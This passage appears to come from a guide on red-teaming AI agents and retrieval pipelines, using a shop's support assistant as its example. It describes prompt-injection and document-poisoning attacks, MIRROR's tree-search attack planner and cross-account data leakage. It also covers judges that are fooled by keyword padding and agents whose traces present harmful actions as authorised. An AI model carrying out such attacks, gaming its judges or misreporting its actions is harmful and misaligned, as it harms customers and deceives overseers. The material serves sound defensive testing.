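| Claude Opus 4.6 | Computer use, no safeguards | 200 | 78.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Computer use, with safeguards | 200 | 57.1% |

The newer model did better in every like-for-like pair, but other comparisons across the table are much less reliable. GPT-6 Astra's two results differ by a factor of 40, partly because the second test allows the attacker 15 attempts. Opus 4.6 has a perfect score on coding while the later Opus 4.8 does not, possibly because the later model's test was harder. The most useful comparison for a buyer is between Opus 4.6's own results. It resisted every attack as a coding agent but usually failed to resist attacks when it operated a computer, so the shop would learn little about its own assistant from a single figure for the model.

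OpenAI trains its models against GPT-Red, so a low score there may partly reflect that training. The benchmark from Gray Swan, an outside testing company, is a useful check, but it uses 1,810 attacks selected from earlier competitions, and an attacker who adapted to Astra might do better. Anthropic reports that Claude Mythos 5 had the best result yet on a Gray Swan benchmark. *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, a review of Anthropic's September card, says resistance to indirect injection improved again.

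The figures for Google's models come from research papers, including PIMiner's results on Gemini 2.5 Pro and the more recent test of Gemini 3.8 Flash that Damianakis and Psounis cite. The table doesn't describe the strongest models on sale, because OpenAI and Anthropic released newer ones in November (OpenAI, *GPT-6.2 System Card*, 2026; Mowshowitz, *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, 2026).

### Side effects

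A successful attack on a live agent has real effects. OpenAI gave GPT-Red a simulated copy of an AI agent that ran a vending machine in its office. GPT-Red refined its attacks on the copy and then used them on the real agent. It cut the price of an expensive item to 50 cents and made the agent order a new item worth over $100 and offer it for 50 cents. Rehearsing in simulation reduced the number of live attempts, but GPT-Red still cancelled another customer's order.

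Testers can avoid real effects by simulating everything. The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) tested whether the model would attack outsiders during a hacking exercise. The institute used Petri, so none of the model's actions reached a real system. The shop's staging copy is a compromise between simulation and a live test because its lookup tool is real but its email tool is disconnected. The planner can still detect that the assistant tried to send an email, but not whether the mail server would have blocked it.

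### Resetting the target between trials

Testing a tool-using agent can leave behind data that affects later trials. If the planner files a ticket in one trial and the assistant leaks an order in the next, the old ticket may have caused the leak. The harness therefore has to restore the order database, the tickets, the assistant's memory and the email outbox before each trial. Deleting the ticket may not be enough, because the search index can keep its own copy.

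If each trial uses five of the shop's 3,000 calls and each reset takes two minutes, resetting after every trial means 600 resets, which add 20 hours to a 2.5-hour run. To save time, the testers can run several staging copies in parallel or reset only after trials that changed something. To test whether an injection persists, they should skip the resets and count the whole sequence as one trial.

A harness that records a rate-limit error ("too many requests") as a refusal makes the target look safer than it is. The harness should wait before retrying, and retries should count towards the query budget.

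A provider may also update the model during the test. OpenAI warns that its comparison scores for older models may come from later versions of those models and differ from the scores it published at launch. The harness should save any version label that comes with a reply, and it can send the same few messages repeatedly throughout the run. If the replies to these messages change noticeably, the testers should check for an update before combining early and late results.

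### Telling a refusal from a block

Suppose customer A asks for B's order and the chat window shows "Sorry, I can't help with that." Several different events could produce that message, and the application's log can separate them:

| What the log contains | What happened | What the planner can conclude |
|---|---|---|
| No call to the model | The input filter blocked the message | Nothing about the model |
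| A model reply, no tool call | The model refused | Nothing about the lookup tool |
| A lookup that returned "access denied" | The tool checked who was asking | The model was willing, but the permission check worked |
| A lookup that returned B's order, then a withheld reply | The output filter caught the leak | The permission check failed |
| A timeout or rate-limit error | The trial didn't run properly | Nothing; repeat it |

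In the fourth case, the lookup tool gave the model an order that customer A had no right to see, and only the filter prevented a leak. The result is easy to misread because A saw nothing, so the probe failed by the attack goal in the scope. If the tool had cancelled the order instead of reading it, the filter would have acted too late.

A planner with only black-box access has to guess whether a filter or the model refused a request. A very fast reply in identical words each time suggests a filter, but a model can also repeat itself. The shop owns the staging copy, so it can have each filter write a code to the log when it blocks something. The planner doesn't need to see these codes during the test if the shop wants it to work like an outside attacker, but the people who review the trace need them to tell the shop which part to fix.

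## Testing retrieval pipelines

The log in the staging copy records whether a filter, the model or the lookup tool stopped a probe. When the assistant answers from old support tickets, the log has to cover more steps. A ticket goes through several steps before it affects a reply, and any of them can let an attack through or stop one by accident.

### From ticket to answer

*Towards Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Mu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) divides the process into building the store, retrieving from it and generating an answer. To build the store, software splits each document into chunks and turns each one into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. When a customer asks a question, the retriever turns it into an embedding too and fetches the chunks with the closest embeddings. A second model, the reranker, often sorts these chunks more carefully and passes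 on only the best few. The shop also needs an access rule that removes tickets the customer has no right to see.

| Stage | What can go wrong at the shop | What the tester records |
|---|---|---|
| Adding documents | A customer files a ticket with false statements or hidden instructions | Who can add text, and whether it enters the store |
| Splitting and indexing | A chunk loses the label that says whose ticket it came from | The label on every chunk |
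| Retrieval and reranking | A planted ticket, or a stranger's, ranks among the best matches | The identity and rank of each chunk |
| Access filter | The filter checks the wrong account | The chunks before and after filtering |
| Answer | The model repeats a falsehood, obeys an instruction, reveals a ticket or refuses a harmless question | The reply and any tool calls |
| Further searches | One bad ticket shapes the next search | Each query and what it returned |

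The last row applies to agentic RAG, which Mishra, Niroula and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, define as a system where the model decides when to search, what to search for and when to stop. They warn that errors can build up as this loop repeats and that false content can persist in the agent's memory. But extra steps can also make attacks less effective. Zhang, Xin and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, found that planted texts did less damage in long conversations, where the system rewrites each question before searching, and in a design that skips unnecessary searches.

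### Scoring retrieval and generation separately

Suppose the testers plant a ticket with a false statement in a copy of the store and run 100 trials. The search retrieves the ticket in 40 of them, and the ticket changes the answer in 10 of those 40. The end-to-end rate is 10%. The conditional rate, which counts only the trials where the model received the ticket, is 10 out of 40, or 25%.

P(answer changes) = P(retrieved) × P(answer changes | retrieved) = 0.40 × 0.25 = 0.10

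When the search returns the ticket, the model resists the false statement 75% of the time. If the shop knows only the first figure, it may think the model resists 90% of the time, because the search does not return the ticket in most trials. If a later change to the search made the ticket appear every time, the end-to-end rate could rise to about 25% with no change to the model.

The two rates also need different repairs. To lower the 40%, the shop can limit who adds text to the store, or search only the customer's own tickets and the shop's help pages. To lower the 25%, it has to change how the model treats retrieved text, or choose another model. A system that retrieved the ticket in only 10 trials but relied on it every time would also score 10% end to end, but it would need the second repair much more urgently.

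In *Can It Reach the Generator?*, Yin, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured prompt injections at these stages in product search. Their system retrieves ten products, a reranker passes five to a model, and the model recommends three. Each attack alters one product's description to get that product recommended. The table covers three of their seven attack methods, tested with keyword search on 200 queries. The fifth column is the share recommended divided by the share passed to the model.

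| Method | Retrieved | Passed to the model | Recommended | Recommended, if passed to the model | Recommended when the test skips retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOA, a fixed instruction | 50.5% | 15.5% | 12.0% | 77% | 41.0% |
| CORE-Reason, refined by a model | 91.0% | 62.5% | 48.0% | 77% | 44.5% |
| TAP, a branching search | 89.5% | 40.5% | 39.5% | 98% | 57.0% |

IOA and CORE-Reason succeed equally often once they reach the model, but CORE-Reason succeeds four times as often overall because more of its attempts get that far. Most TAP attempts fail before reaching the model, and those that reach it almost always succeed. Earlier studies put the altered text directly into the model's input, which made IOA look more than three times as effective as it was. Success rates for attempts that reach the model should be compared with a 60% baseline, because picking three of five products at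 random would include the altered one that often. Yin and colleagues used one small model, Qwen3-8B, so the comparison between stages is more useful than the exact rates.

*Semantic Chameleon* (2026) has examples of both kinds of repair. When keyword search was combined with embedding search, the rate at which the attack's documents were retrieved together fell from 38% to zero. In a separate test of 15 scenarios per model, the attack succeeded in 7 with GPT-5.3 and in 14 with Llama 4.

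Published success rates don't always use the same denominator. *GuardRAG* (2026) counts successes over all queries, whether or not the system retrieved a planted document. Another paper could count successes over only the queries that retrieved one, and report a higher rate for the same system.

### Planted documents since PoisonedRAG

*PoisonedRAG* (Zou, Geng and colleagues, 2024) reports the best-known result on planted documents. Adding five planted texts per question to stores of millions of texts made the system give the attacker's chosen answer about 90% of the time. The rate was 97% on Natural Questions, a standard question set with about 2.7 million texts.

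They assumed that the attacker could add text to the store and knew the question in advance, but couldn't read the store or query the model. At the shop, adding text takes only a customer account. Knowing the question is harder, because customers ask about their parcels in their own words.

Zhang and colleagues included PoisonedRAG in RAG Security Bench, which covers 13 attacks and 7 defences. With GPT-4o-mini as the model, PoisonedRAG succeeded on 62% of the Natural Questions targets. They attributed the drop from the original result to the change of model, since the original model was no longer available. Adding more texts with correct answers to the store cut the success rate to 11%, and adding still more cut it to 3%, because the correct texts displaced the planted ones in the search results. A later attack's success rate fell by a smaller proportion, from 88% to 20%.

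A large store therefore offers some protection, but only where many documents contain the right answer. The shop may have only one ticket about a given parcel, so there would be few genuine tickets to counter a planted one.

Some planted texts are designed to block answers instead of changing them. In the same benchmark, one such attack made the system refuse 87% of the targeted questions. Testers can easily miss this, because most red teaming treats a refusal as a good result. The shop should ask the same harmless questions before and after planting a ticket, and count the refusals each time. Defences that changed how the model used its documents cut this attack's success rate to 1% or less, but only reduced PoisonedRAG's from 62% to about 57%.

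TrustRAG, which filters suspicious documents and then tries to settle contradictions, reduced PoisonedRAG's success rate to 5%. Dahal and Xiong (2026), in *Prevented is Not Protected*, tested an adapted version of TrustRAG more closely. They ran each of 100 questions four times, once for each combination of planted text or none and defence or none. On HotpotQA, another question set, with one planted passage per question, TrustRAG removed the attacker's answer from 20 replies, but the answer newly appeared in 20 others, so the total stayed at 60.

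A simple text search showed no net gain from TrustRAG, because the false answer disappeared from 20 replies and appeared in 20 others. The researchers then read all 40 replies. Sixteen of the 20 removals were real, but 14 of the 20 new cases mentioned the false answer only to question or reject it, so the net gain was 10 questions. It is unclear whether TrustRAG also keeps ordinary answers useful, because the judge model gave no clear verdict on the correctness of 147 of 200 answers to normal questions.

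In the runs without planted text, the attacker's answer still appeared in 17 of 100 replies, so a tester who skipped those runs would have blamed the planted passage for errors the system already made.

Dahal and Xiong also tested detectors that look for unusual patterns in the retrieval scores. With one planted passage, two of the detectors caught 59 of the 60 replies that contained the attacker's answer. With five planted passages, they caught none of the 96 such replies, probably because the planted passages dominated the results and no longer stood out. A test that plants only one ticket could therefore greatly overstate how well such a detector works.

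Detectors can also score well by recognising how researchers built the test documents. Kumar and Sahaym (2026), in *Ranking Is Not Deciding*, removed one regular feature from the planted texts in a common test set. Retrievers still fetched 93% of the texts, but the share that one published filter missed rose from 19% to 76%. Of the 21 defence evaluations they reviewed, 12 gave no false-positive rate at the setting the defence uses. The shop would need that rate to know how many legitimate tickets a filter would discard.

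### Disclosure across accounts and leakage of the store

The shop's attack goal is disclosure, which can happen without planted text if the search returns customer B's ticket for customer A's query. As with the lookup tool, the log can show this even when the reply doesn't.

Checking only the logged-in user's permissions may not be enough. *Enterprise AI Must Enforce Participant-Aware Access Control* (2025) argues that everyone who will receive the output must have permission to see what went into it. For example, a support worker with access to every ticket might ask the assistant to draft a reply to customer A. If the search retrieves customer B's ticket, the worker is allowed to see it, but customer A will read the reply. The testers therefore need a staff account as well as two customer accounts.

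Some systems use a model to decide what each user may see. *ARBITER* (2025) reports 85% accuracy for such a filter, tested on invented roles, and describes a remaining gap before it would be ready for use. The shop can more simply compare the customer number on the ticket with the one on the account. Ordinary software can do this exactly, and a script can test every pairing of test account and ticket without a planner. A planner is more useful for finding routes around the check, such as a summary that mixes several customers' tickets and carries no customer number.

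An attacker may also try to extract as much of the store as possible. In *SoK*, Bodea, Meisenbacher and colleagues (2026) reviewed 72 papers on privacy in retrieval systems and found that leaks can start at many points along the pipeline, including the stored data and the retrieved chunks. Few of the papers specified which kind of leak their work was meant to prevent.

In *Protection Is Not One Event*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that only 21 of 118 papers on defences mainly measured whether protected content leaked. In their own experiment, a guard against copying reduced long verbatim passages to 0%, but an attacker who could ask three questions and adapt them still recovered 48.3% of the hidden facts. A tester who searched the replies for exact sentences from tickets would have reported no leak. Testers can measure leaks better by putting a known set of invented facts in the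 test tickets and counting how many the planner recovers.

Liu and colleagues add that a low leakage score means little unless the same attack works on an unprotected system. In one study they cite, an attack meant to reconstruct clinical notes failed almost completely even without a defence. The shop's testers can check for this by switching off the access filter in the staging copy and seeing whether their probes then recover B's facts.

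### MIRROR and tree search

*MIRROR* (Singh, Murillo and colleagues, June 2026) describes a planner from Fujitsu for testing agentic retrieval systems. The planner chooses its probes by searching a tree that starts with a first draft of a probe and branches at each possible edit. With five possible edits at each of six steps, there are 15,625 sequences, too many to try. Monte Carlo tree search tries a sample of them, uses the results to estimate how good each branch is, and makes more of its remaining attempts on the promising branches.

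It also has to keep trying branches it has neglected. At each draft s, MIRROR picks the edit a with the highest value of

Q(s,a) + c × P(a|s) × √N(s) / (1 + N(s,a))

Q is the edit's average score so far. N(s) is the number of visits to the draft, and N(s,a) is the number of times the search has tried the edit there. P is a prior estimate of how promising the edit is, and c is a constant set to √2. Suppose the draft has had 16 visits and two edits each have a P of 0.2. One has averaged 0.5 over nine tries, which gives it a value of 0.61. The other scored 0.3 on its only try, which gives it a value of 0.87, so the search tries it next.

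MIRROR first sends its probes to a simulator, a model that stands in for the target, and a judge model scores the replies. For text attacks, it runs 24 of these simulations per case, up to six edits deep. It then replays the best candidates on the real target, with at most eight calls per case, and counts only the attacks that succeed there.

P comes from MIRROR's memory, an archive of successful attacks. For each case, MIRROR looks up the five most similar attacks and favours the kinds of edit they used. To keep it from copying them, a novelty gate rejects any candidate that matches a known attack or one already accepted in the session. The gate ignores differences in spacing, capitals and punctuation, but a reworded copy can still pass.

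MIRROR covers four attack routes: planted text, images that contain instructions, direct questions, and attempts to make the system choose the wrong tool or give a tool the wrong input. The table shows success rates for the two routes on which Singh and colleagues compared all the text methods, with 100 cases each.

| Method | Planted text | Planted text, excluding known attacks | Direct questions |
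|---|---|---|---|
| MIRROR | 47% | 47% | 31% |
| Fresh prompts, without search | 63% | 63% | 24% |
| GCG, adapted to work without the model's weights | 79% | 79% | 1% |
| PAIR | 77% | 7% | 3% |
| TAP | 72% | 6% | 0% |
| Attacks drawn from the memory | 58% | 9% | 20% |

On 25 image cases, MIRROR succeeded 76% of the time, compared with 52% for the better of two simpler methods. On 100 tool-choice cases, it succeeded 97% of the time, compared with 86% for the competing method, and needed half as many calls per success.

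The novelty figures are useful because they show that PAIR and TAP look strong on planted text only when one counts the attacks they copied from the archive. But MIRROR had the lowest raw success rate on planted text, and asking a model for fresh prompts succeeded more often without repeating any known attack. On direct questions, MIRROR beat fresh prompts by only seven cases.

Singh and colleagues emphasise that MIRROR's results vary the least across routes, relative to their average. Consistency is a weak argument for a testing tool, because a tool that succeeded 1% of the time on every route would be perfectly consistent. MIRROR's figure also covers four routes, while the figures for the text methods cover two.

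The MIRROR evaluation has no ablation that removes the memory, the gate or the final replay one at a time, so how much each adds is unknown. The closest evidence is a stress test in which the target refused known attacks. With 10,000 of them blocked, PAIR and TAP repeated themselves in 93% to 97% of their output, while MIRROR rarely did. The limits on calls also don't count the work done by MIRROR's own models.

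The bigger problem for the shop is that the planted-text test skips retrieval. The harness adds a fixed planted passage to the model's input, and MIRROR then improves the user's question. Someone attacking the shop could write a ticket but couldn't choose how another customer words a question. Singh and colleagues also tried MIRROR on CyberRAG, an assistant for security analysts that does search a document store, but the simpler methods did better on its 37 cases. They suggest that the archive was a poor match for this target and that the simulator may have predicted CyberRAG's behaviour badly.

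### ART-SafeBench and other test sets

MIRROR's archive comes from ART-SafeBench, which the same team released. The version 2.0.0 package contains 41,815 records, and software that imports outside datasets brings the total to at least 41,991. About 13,600 records concern planted text, 2,500 concern images, 11,300 concern direct questions and 14,600 concern the choice of tools.

For most of the records, one model proposed an attack, a second predicted how a target would behave and a third judged the result. The team kept only the attacks judged successful. Such a record therefore shows that an attack worked on a simulated target, and the shop would have to rerun the attack to learn anything about its own assistant.

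Other test sets cover different failures. *Context-Aware Prompt Injection Detection via Small Language Models in RAG Pipelines* (2026) describes SafeRAG, which has four kinds of attack, including contradictory documents, hidden advertising and blocked answers. *LeakDojo* (2026) measures how much of a store an attacker can extract, and how reranking, rewriting the question or summarising the documents affects this. *Benchmarking Knowledge-Extraction Attack and Defense on Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) compares defences against extraction at different stages of the pipeline.

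These sets help testers choose which failures to look for, but testers need a copy of the shop's data store to check whether its access rule works on its tickets.

### Working on a copy of the store

The copy should split tickets the same way as the live store and use the same retriever, reranker and access rules, but hold invented tickets instead of real ones. The invented tickets should roughly match the real ones in number, length and how often they repeat the same information. If the copy holds only ten tickets and the search returns five, half the store comes back for every question, and a planted ticket will look far more dangerous than it is.

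Each test ticket needs a unique, harmless marker, such as a made-up reference number, and a register entry recording who filed it, when and for which trial. If the marker turns up in a search result, the testers know which ticket the search fetched. A model may leave the marker out when it paraphrases, so each ticket should also contain an invented fact that appears nowhere else.

When a planted ticket seems to have changed an answer, the testers can remove it from the retrieved text and ask the question again. Dahal and Xiong did this for 90 questions on which five planted passages had produced the attacker's answer. The attacker's answer disappeared in 87 cases, and in the other three something else may have caused it.

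Deleting test documents after a test may not remove their embeddings. In *Ghost Vectors*, Chakraborttii, García Alvarado and colleagues (2026) deleted 500 of 5,000 records from ChromaDB, a widely used store for embeddings. Searches no longer returned the records, but all 500 embeddings were still in the index file. In a test on 98 short biographies of real people, the researchers recovered about a quarter of the names from deleted embeddings. Backups can also preserve deleted embeddings.

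At the end of the engagement, the shop should therefore destroy the whole copy, including its index files, backups and any memory the assistant built up, instead of deleting tickets one by one. If a test ticket has reached the live store by mistake, the shop needs to rebuild the index without it and then search for its marker. Using invented records also limits the harm if a file is overlooked, because it contains no real customer data.

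## Judging whether a probe succeeded

Markers and invented facts make leaks easier to spot, but a judge still has to decide which replies count as leaks. Suppose the shop's assistant tells customer A that it can't discuss other people's orders, but that parcels to Harbour Street will arrive on Thursday. A never mentioned Harbour Street, where customer B lives. A rule that detects refusals would score this probe as a failure, and so would a search for B's order number, but a person who knew B's address would call the reply a leak.

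### What each kind of judge checks

| Judge | The question it answers | A mistake it could make at the shop |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal-phrase matching | Does the reply lack a stock refusal? | Counts an ordinary answer about A's own parcel as a leak |
| Safety classifier, a model trained to sort text into safe and unsafe | Does the text fit one of the classifier's categories of harm? | Passes B's delivery date, which looks harmless on its own |
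| Language model with a rubric | Does the reply meet the written criteria, as this model reads them? | Accepts an order that the assistant made up |
| Programmatic check | Did one specified event happen? | Misses a leak by a route that nobody specified |
| Person | Does the reply meet the criteria, as far as this person can tell? | Doesn't know which details are B's |

Phrase matching takes the least compute of the methods for judging a probe, and it is the crudest. *Did the LLM Answer the Question?* (Davis, Emil-Popescu and Jana, 2026) gives the example of a model that was asked to write an advert persuading children to eat laundry detergent but warned parents about the danger instead. A phrase-matching judge counted the warning as a success because it didn't open with a stock refusal.

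Language models make subtler mistakes as judges. In one example, a model was asked for ways to mine cryptocurrency on hijacked devices. Its reply began "Certainly" but then explained how to investigate a compromised wallet, and a model judge scored it as a success.

An attack's measured success rate can depend heavily on the choice of judge model. Davis and colleagues scored an attack called I-GCG with three judge models and the same judging prompt, and its success rate ranged from 6% to 88%. In the method they propose instead, a model sees only the reply and reconstructs the request it would answer. It then compares this reconstruction with five similar decoys to see which is closest to the real request. This cut the range from 82 percentage points to 12.

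The method misses successes when the reply is too short to reconstruct anything from. It would suit the shop badly, because a reply as short as "Yes, on Tuesday" could be a leak. All three judge models were small, with 8 to 12 billion parameters, and larger ones may disagree less.

### Eight judges on the same replies

*What Counts as Attack Success?* (Wan, Alvarado Garcia et al., 2026) reviewed 76 red-teaming papers to see where their definitions of harm came from. Sixty-six reported an attack success rate, but only five of the 76 developed their own definition, and 23 gave none. Another 23 took a definition from earlier work and 18 left it to the judge model; some did both.

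The researchers then applied eight judges from these papers to the same replies. They used 520 harmful requests, two attacks and two older models, Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B, which gave 2,080 replies. One of the researchers labelled the 1,040 replies to the weaker attack, GCG, and found 48 successes.

| Judge | Success on Llama-2 | Success on Llama-3 | Successes missed | False alarms | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
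| Human labels | 4.2% | 5.0% | | | |
| Refusal phrases | 6.7% | 6.3% | 7 | 27 | .69 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 6.7% | 5.8% | 3 | 20 | .79 |
| HarmBench classifier | 4.4% | 1.9% | 21 | 6 | .65 |
| OpenAI Moderation | 3.5% | 7.7% | 35 | 45 | .21 |
| GPT-4o, 1 to 5, no criteria | 4.6% | 4.6% | 16 | 16 | .65 |
| GPT-4o, safe or unsafe, no criteria | 4.4% | 5.2% | 10 | 12 | .76 |
| GPT-4o, 0 to 10, with criteria | 6.3% | 6.2% | 7 | 24 | .71 |
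| GPT-4o, yes or no, with criteria | 4.4% | 4.6% | 9 | 8 | .81 |

The last column is Cohen's kappa, which measures how far two judges agree beyond what chance would produce:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. It is useful here because successes are so rare that two judges would agree on most replies by chance. OpenAI Moderation agreed with the human labels on 960 of the 1,040 replies (92.3%), but its kappa is only .21 because two judges who labelled replies as successes that rarely would agree on 90.3% by chance. A judge that labelled every reply a failure would have agreed with the human labels 95.4% of the time, with a kappa of zero.

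A judge can also get the success rate right while misjudging individual probes. The GPT-4o judge with a scale of 1 to 5 marked 48 probes as successful, the same number as the human did, but 16 of those had actually failed, and it missed 16 that had succeeded. A red team has to write up each successful probe so that the flaw can be fixed. The 16 false successes would therefore waste the shop's time, and the flaws behind the 16 missed ones would go unrepaired.

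Two of the judges disagreed about which model was easier to attack, with the HarmBench classifier rating Llama-2 easier and OpenAI Moderation rating Llama-3 easier. The human labels showed little difference between the two models. The HarmBench classifier missed 16 of the 26 successful attacks on Llama-3, mostly requests for misinformation such as fake reviews. OpenAI Moderation flagged 34 harmless Llama-3 replies, of which 32 were apparently refusals, many mentioning bombs or weapons. Only the difference measured by OpenAI Moderation remained statistically significant after correction for the number of tests.

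Judges are more likely to agree on a ranking when the difference is large. The second attack alters the model's internals to suppress refusals, and all eight judges scored it 58 to 91 points higher than GCG. A tester can probably trust almost any judge to tell those two attacks apart, but not to rank two models that differ by a point or two.

The study's main weakness is that its human labels came from one author. That author wrote the criterion after a pilot, fixed it before labelling and didn't see the judges' verdicts, but other people might have labelled some replies differently. Wan and colleagues therefore treat the labels as a reference point rather than the truth.

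### Where to set the cutoff

A judge that gives a score needs a cutoff for success, and changing the cutoff can affect the result as much as changing the judge. When Wan and colleagues counted scores of 3 or more on the 1-to-5 scale as successes, GCG succeeded 4.6% of the time. When they counted only a 5, as some papers do, the rate fell to 1.3%. The cutoff hardly affected the 0-to-10 judge, whose results stayed between 5.6% and 6.2%, because most of its scores were near 0 or 10.

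The same score can also mean different things on different scales. The prompt for that 1-to-5 judge defines a 5 as "extremely harmful", and the judge receives the reply without the request. RedDarwin also counts only a 5 as a success, but its judge receives both the request and the reply, and a 5 means that the reply fully complies with specific, usable content. A complete but fairly mild answer could get a 5 from RedDarwin's judge and a 2 from the other.

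### Why RedDarwin's judge did so well

Ma and colleagues had two people score 100 pairs of requests and replies from RedDarwin's experiments. One person agreed with the judge on 95% of the pairs and the other on 96%. The judge counted 47 successes, and the two people counted 42 and 45 respectively. These figures imply kappas of about .90 and .92, higher than those of any judge in Wan and colleagues' comparison.

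Both results can be right, because they measure different things. RedDarwin's two annotators used the judge's own rubric, so the check shows that the judge applies that rubric much as a person would, but not that the rubric sets the right threshold. Wan and colleagues' eight judges used different definitions of harm, so one person's written criterion could not match all of them. Wan and colleagues also chose judges to reflect common practice, including some weak ones, while RedDarwin used a single, more recent model.

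Nearly half of the replies in the RedDarwin sample were successes, compared with fewer than one in twenty of the GCG replies. The RedDarwin sample came from the system's own results, including its evolved attacks, so it is better evidence than a check on someone else's dataset.

The judge's errors still tend to be false successes. The first annotator disagreed with the judge five times, and the totals show that each time the judge had counted a success the annotator rejected. *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (2026) found the same pattern with Llama Guard 3, which agreed with people on 94.8% of 97 replies (kappa .90). All five of its errors were false successes.

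Llama Guard 3 had a kappa of .79 in Wan and colleagues' comparison, so a judge's kappa applies only to one set of replies and one criterion. *MultiBreak* (2026) found that judges' agreement with people also varied with the target model, and that two recent judges gave success rates that differed by about 30% for two of the targets. If the shop switches to another model, its testers should check the judge again.

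### Compliance and consequence

Wan and colleagues separate two questions that judges often confuse: whether the model did what the request asked, and whether the result could cause harm. In one example, a model agreed to explain how to make a bomb, then gave a recipe for sauce. In another, a model answered a request for fake news with an absurd story about pirates who demanded a victim's underwear. Two of the classifiers flagged the story for violence, while two other judges treated it as a parody.

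One criterion for success depends on how serious the request is. For requests about weapons or hacking, a reply that gives steps towards the goal counts as a success even if the steps wouldn't work. Fake news counts only if it could plausibly cause harm.

The shop needs its own criterion for success. If the assistant agrees to reveal B's order but then invents one, it has complied without revealing any of B's information. The shop would still want to know, since an assistant that agrees to such a request may reveal a real order next time. The testers could record this as a separate result and count a probe as successful only if the reply contains a true fact about B's order that A didn't supply.

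An agent with tools can refuse a request in words and still cause harm. *V³AST-Bench* (2026), a test set for coding agents, counts verified harm even if the agent later refuses or repairs it. If evidence is missing and nothing else proves harm, it marks the result as unresolved rather than safe. *MMSkillRisk* (2026) counts a dangerous operation once the agent submits it to a tool, but doesn't count a plan or a quoted command. *AgentTrap* (2026) separates attacks that the agent blocked from those that never reached it, which a pass-or-fail result would combine.

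The definition of success affects conclusions as well as totals. In *Threat-Preserving Representation Sensitivity in Agent-Security Benchmarks*, Karamchandani, Nagasubramaniam and colleagues (2026) gave neutral names to threatening-sounding tools in one benchmark. The attack success rate on GPT-5-mini rose by about 12 points with the scoring rules unchanged. But how sensitive the benchmark seemed to the new names depended on whether a success required only a tool call or also the absence of a refusal. Because tool names can affect results, it would be sensible for the shop to keep the live names in its staging copy.

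### Checking what the agent changed

A programmatic check can settle many of these cases by inspecting the system itself. *OpenComputer* (2026) compared hard-coded checks with a model judge on 120 computer tasks. The checks agreed with human verdicts on 113 tasks, and the model judge agreed on 95. The comparison tested whether the agent had finished its work, which is easier to specify in advance than every way it might cause harm.

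Setia, Neekhra and Gupta (2026) show in *Widening Harm Evaluation Coverage with a Judge That Reads the World* that a check that looks for a stolen file at a particular location will miss the same file under a different name. They gave a language model read-only tools to inspect the system after the agent had finished, and compared it with a model that read only the trace.

In two of the three environments, the trace judge found 53% of the confirmed harms, while the two judges together found 94%. In the third, the figures were 67% and 77%. Each judge caught cases the other missed. For example, if an agent complies with a harmful instruction but leaves the system unchanged, only the trace shows it.

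A single judge that could both read the trace and inspect the system worked less well than two separate judges, because it gathered less evidence than the judge that could only inspect the system. But two judges raise more false alarms. Across 86 harmless runs, the trace judge raised 6 and the system judge raised 14.

Another weakness of the trace is that the agent writes part of it. Setia and colleagues kept the harmful action the same and added wording that presented it as authorised. The trace judge then caught only one of the six cases, down from four, while the judge that inspected the system caught all six. Six cases are too few to be conclusive, but the result is a good reason not to rely on the agent's own account of what it did.

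They suggest running the more expensive judge once to find routes that the fixed checks miss, then writing fixed checks for those routes. At the shop, this might show that the assistant had copied B's address into A's saved delivery notes, where nobody had thought to look. Testers can also pass the results of programmatic checks to a model judge, as *CART* (2026) does with signals from its sandbox.

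### Keeping the planner away from the final judge

Like the systems that rewrite their own strategies, an ordinary planner can learn its judge's mistakes, because it repeats whatever scored well.

*AI Finds A Way* (2026) includes Mikayel Samvelyan's account of working on Rainbow Teaming, an early automated red-teaming system. The system archived the prompts whose replies a classifier rated most likely to be unsafe. Some of these prompts were so unusual that they confused the classifier as well as the target. The classifier began to mark safe replies as unsafe, and the archive filled up with prompts that didn't work. The team switched to a judge that made comparisons instead of giving scores, which was harder to fool.

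In *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026), an optimiser learned to exploit its judge's bias towards certain keywords by putting a paragraph full of them before every answer. A red-teaming planner could discover the same exploit by chance, although that work wasn't red teaming.

In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, people labelled 6,642 replies that one judge had already flagged as harmful, and the researchers tested four other judges on a balanced selection of them. On average, these judges did only slightly better than chance. The selection left out the easy cases, since the first judge had already removed most of the plain refusals, so the result doesn't necessarily contradict RedDarwin's 95%. A search that keeps only high scores produces a similar selection.

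One attack in that study sends up to 10,000 variants of a request and keeps the best reply. In one comparison, it had the highest success rate of all the attacks before the researchers corrected for false successes, and the lowest afterwards. Such corrections are part of the statistical analysis of the whole run.

The simplest remedy is to use one judge during the run and another for the final score, and never to show the planner the second judge's verdicts. The second judge needs to make different mistakes from the first, and another language model may make the same ones. *A Coin Flip for Safety* found some behaviours on which the judges were almost unanimous and consistently wrong. A programmatic check or a person is therefore a better second judge than a similar model with a similar prompt.

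People also need to label a sample of replies from the run itself, without seeing the judge's verdicts. The sample should include replies that the judge rejected, because otherwise nobody will find the leaks it missed. Testers shouldn't use the same sample both to improve the judge and to report its accuracy. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, a judge agreed with people on 80% of the 15 cases used to tune it, but on only 51.9% of the full set of 54.

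Using several judges can help decide which replies people should read. In Wan and colleagues' comparison, all eight judges rejected 918 of the 1,040 replies, and at most three of those were successes according to the human labels. A person who read the other 122 would have found nearly all of the 48 human-labelled successes. If the planner has been optimising against one of the judges, it would be safer to also read some of the replies that the judges unanimously rejected and some that they unanimously accepted.

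Judging is easier in the shop example, because the testers know every fact about B's invented order and can search for them. But the search can report a false leak. The planner can log in as B and see B's order number. If it then mentions the number while logged in as A, the assistant may repeat it in a refusal, and the search will match it. The harness should count a fact as leaked only if nothing sent from A's account already contained it.

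A person should read every apparent leak before the harness ends the run. Otherwise, a false alarm would leave most of the 3,000 calls unused. The review might take a few minutes, since the shop has only one attack goal.

### Refusals that count as failures

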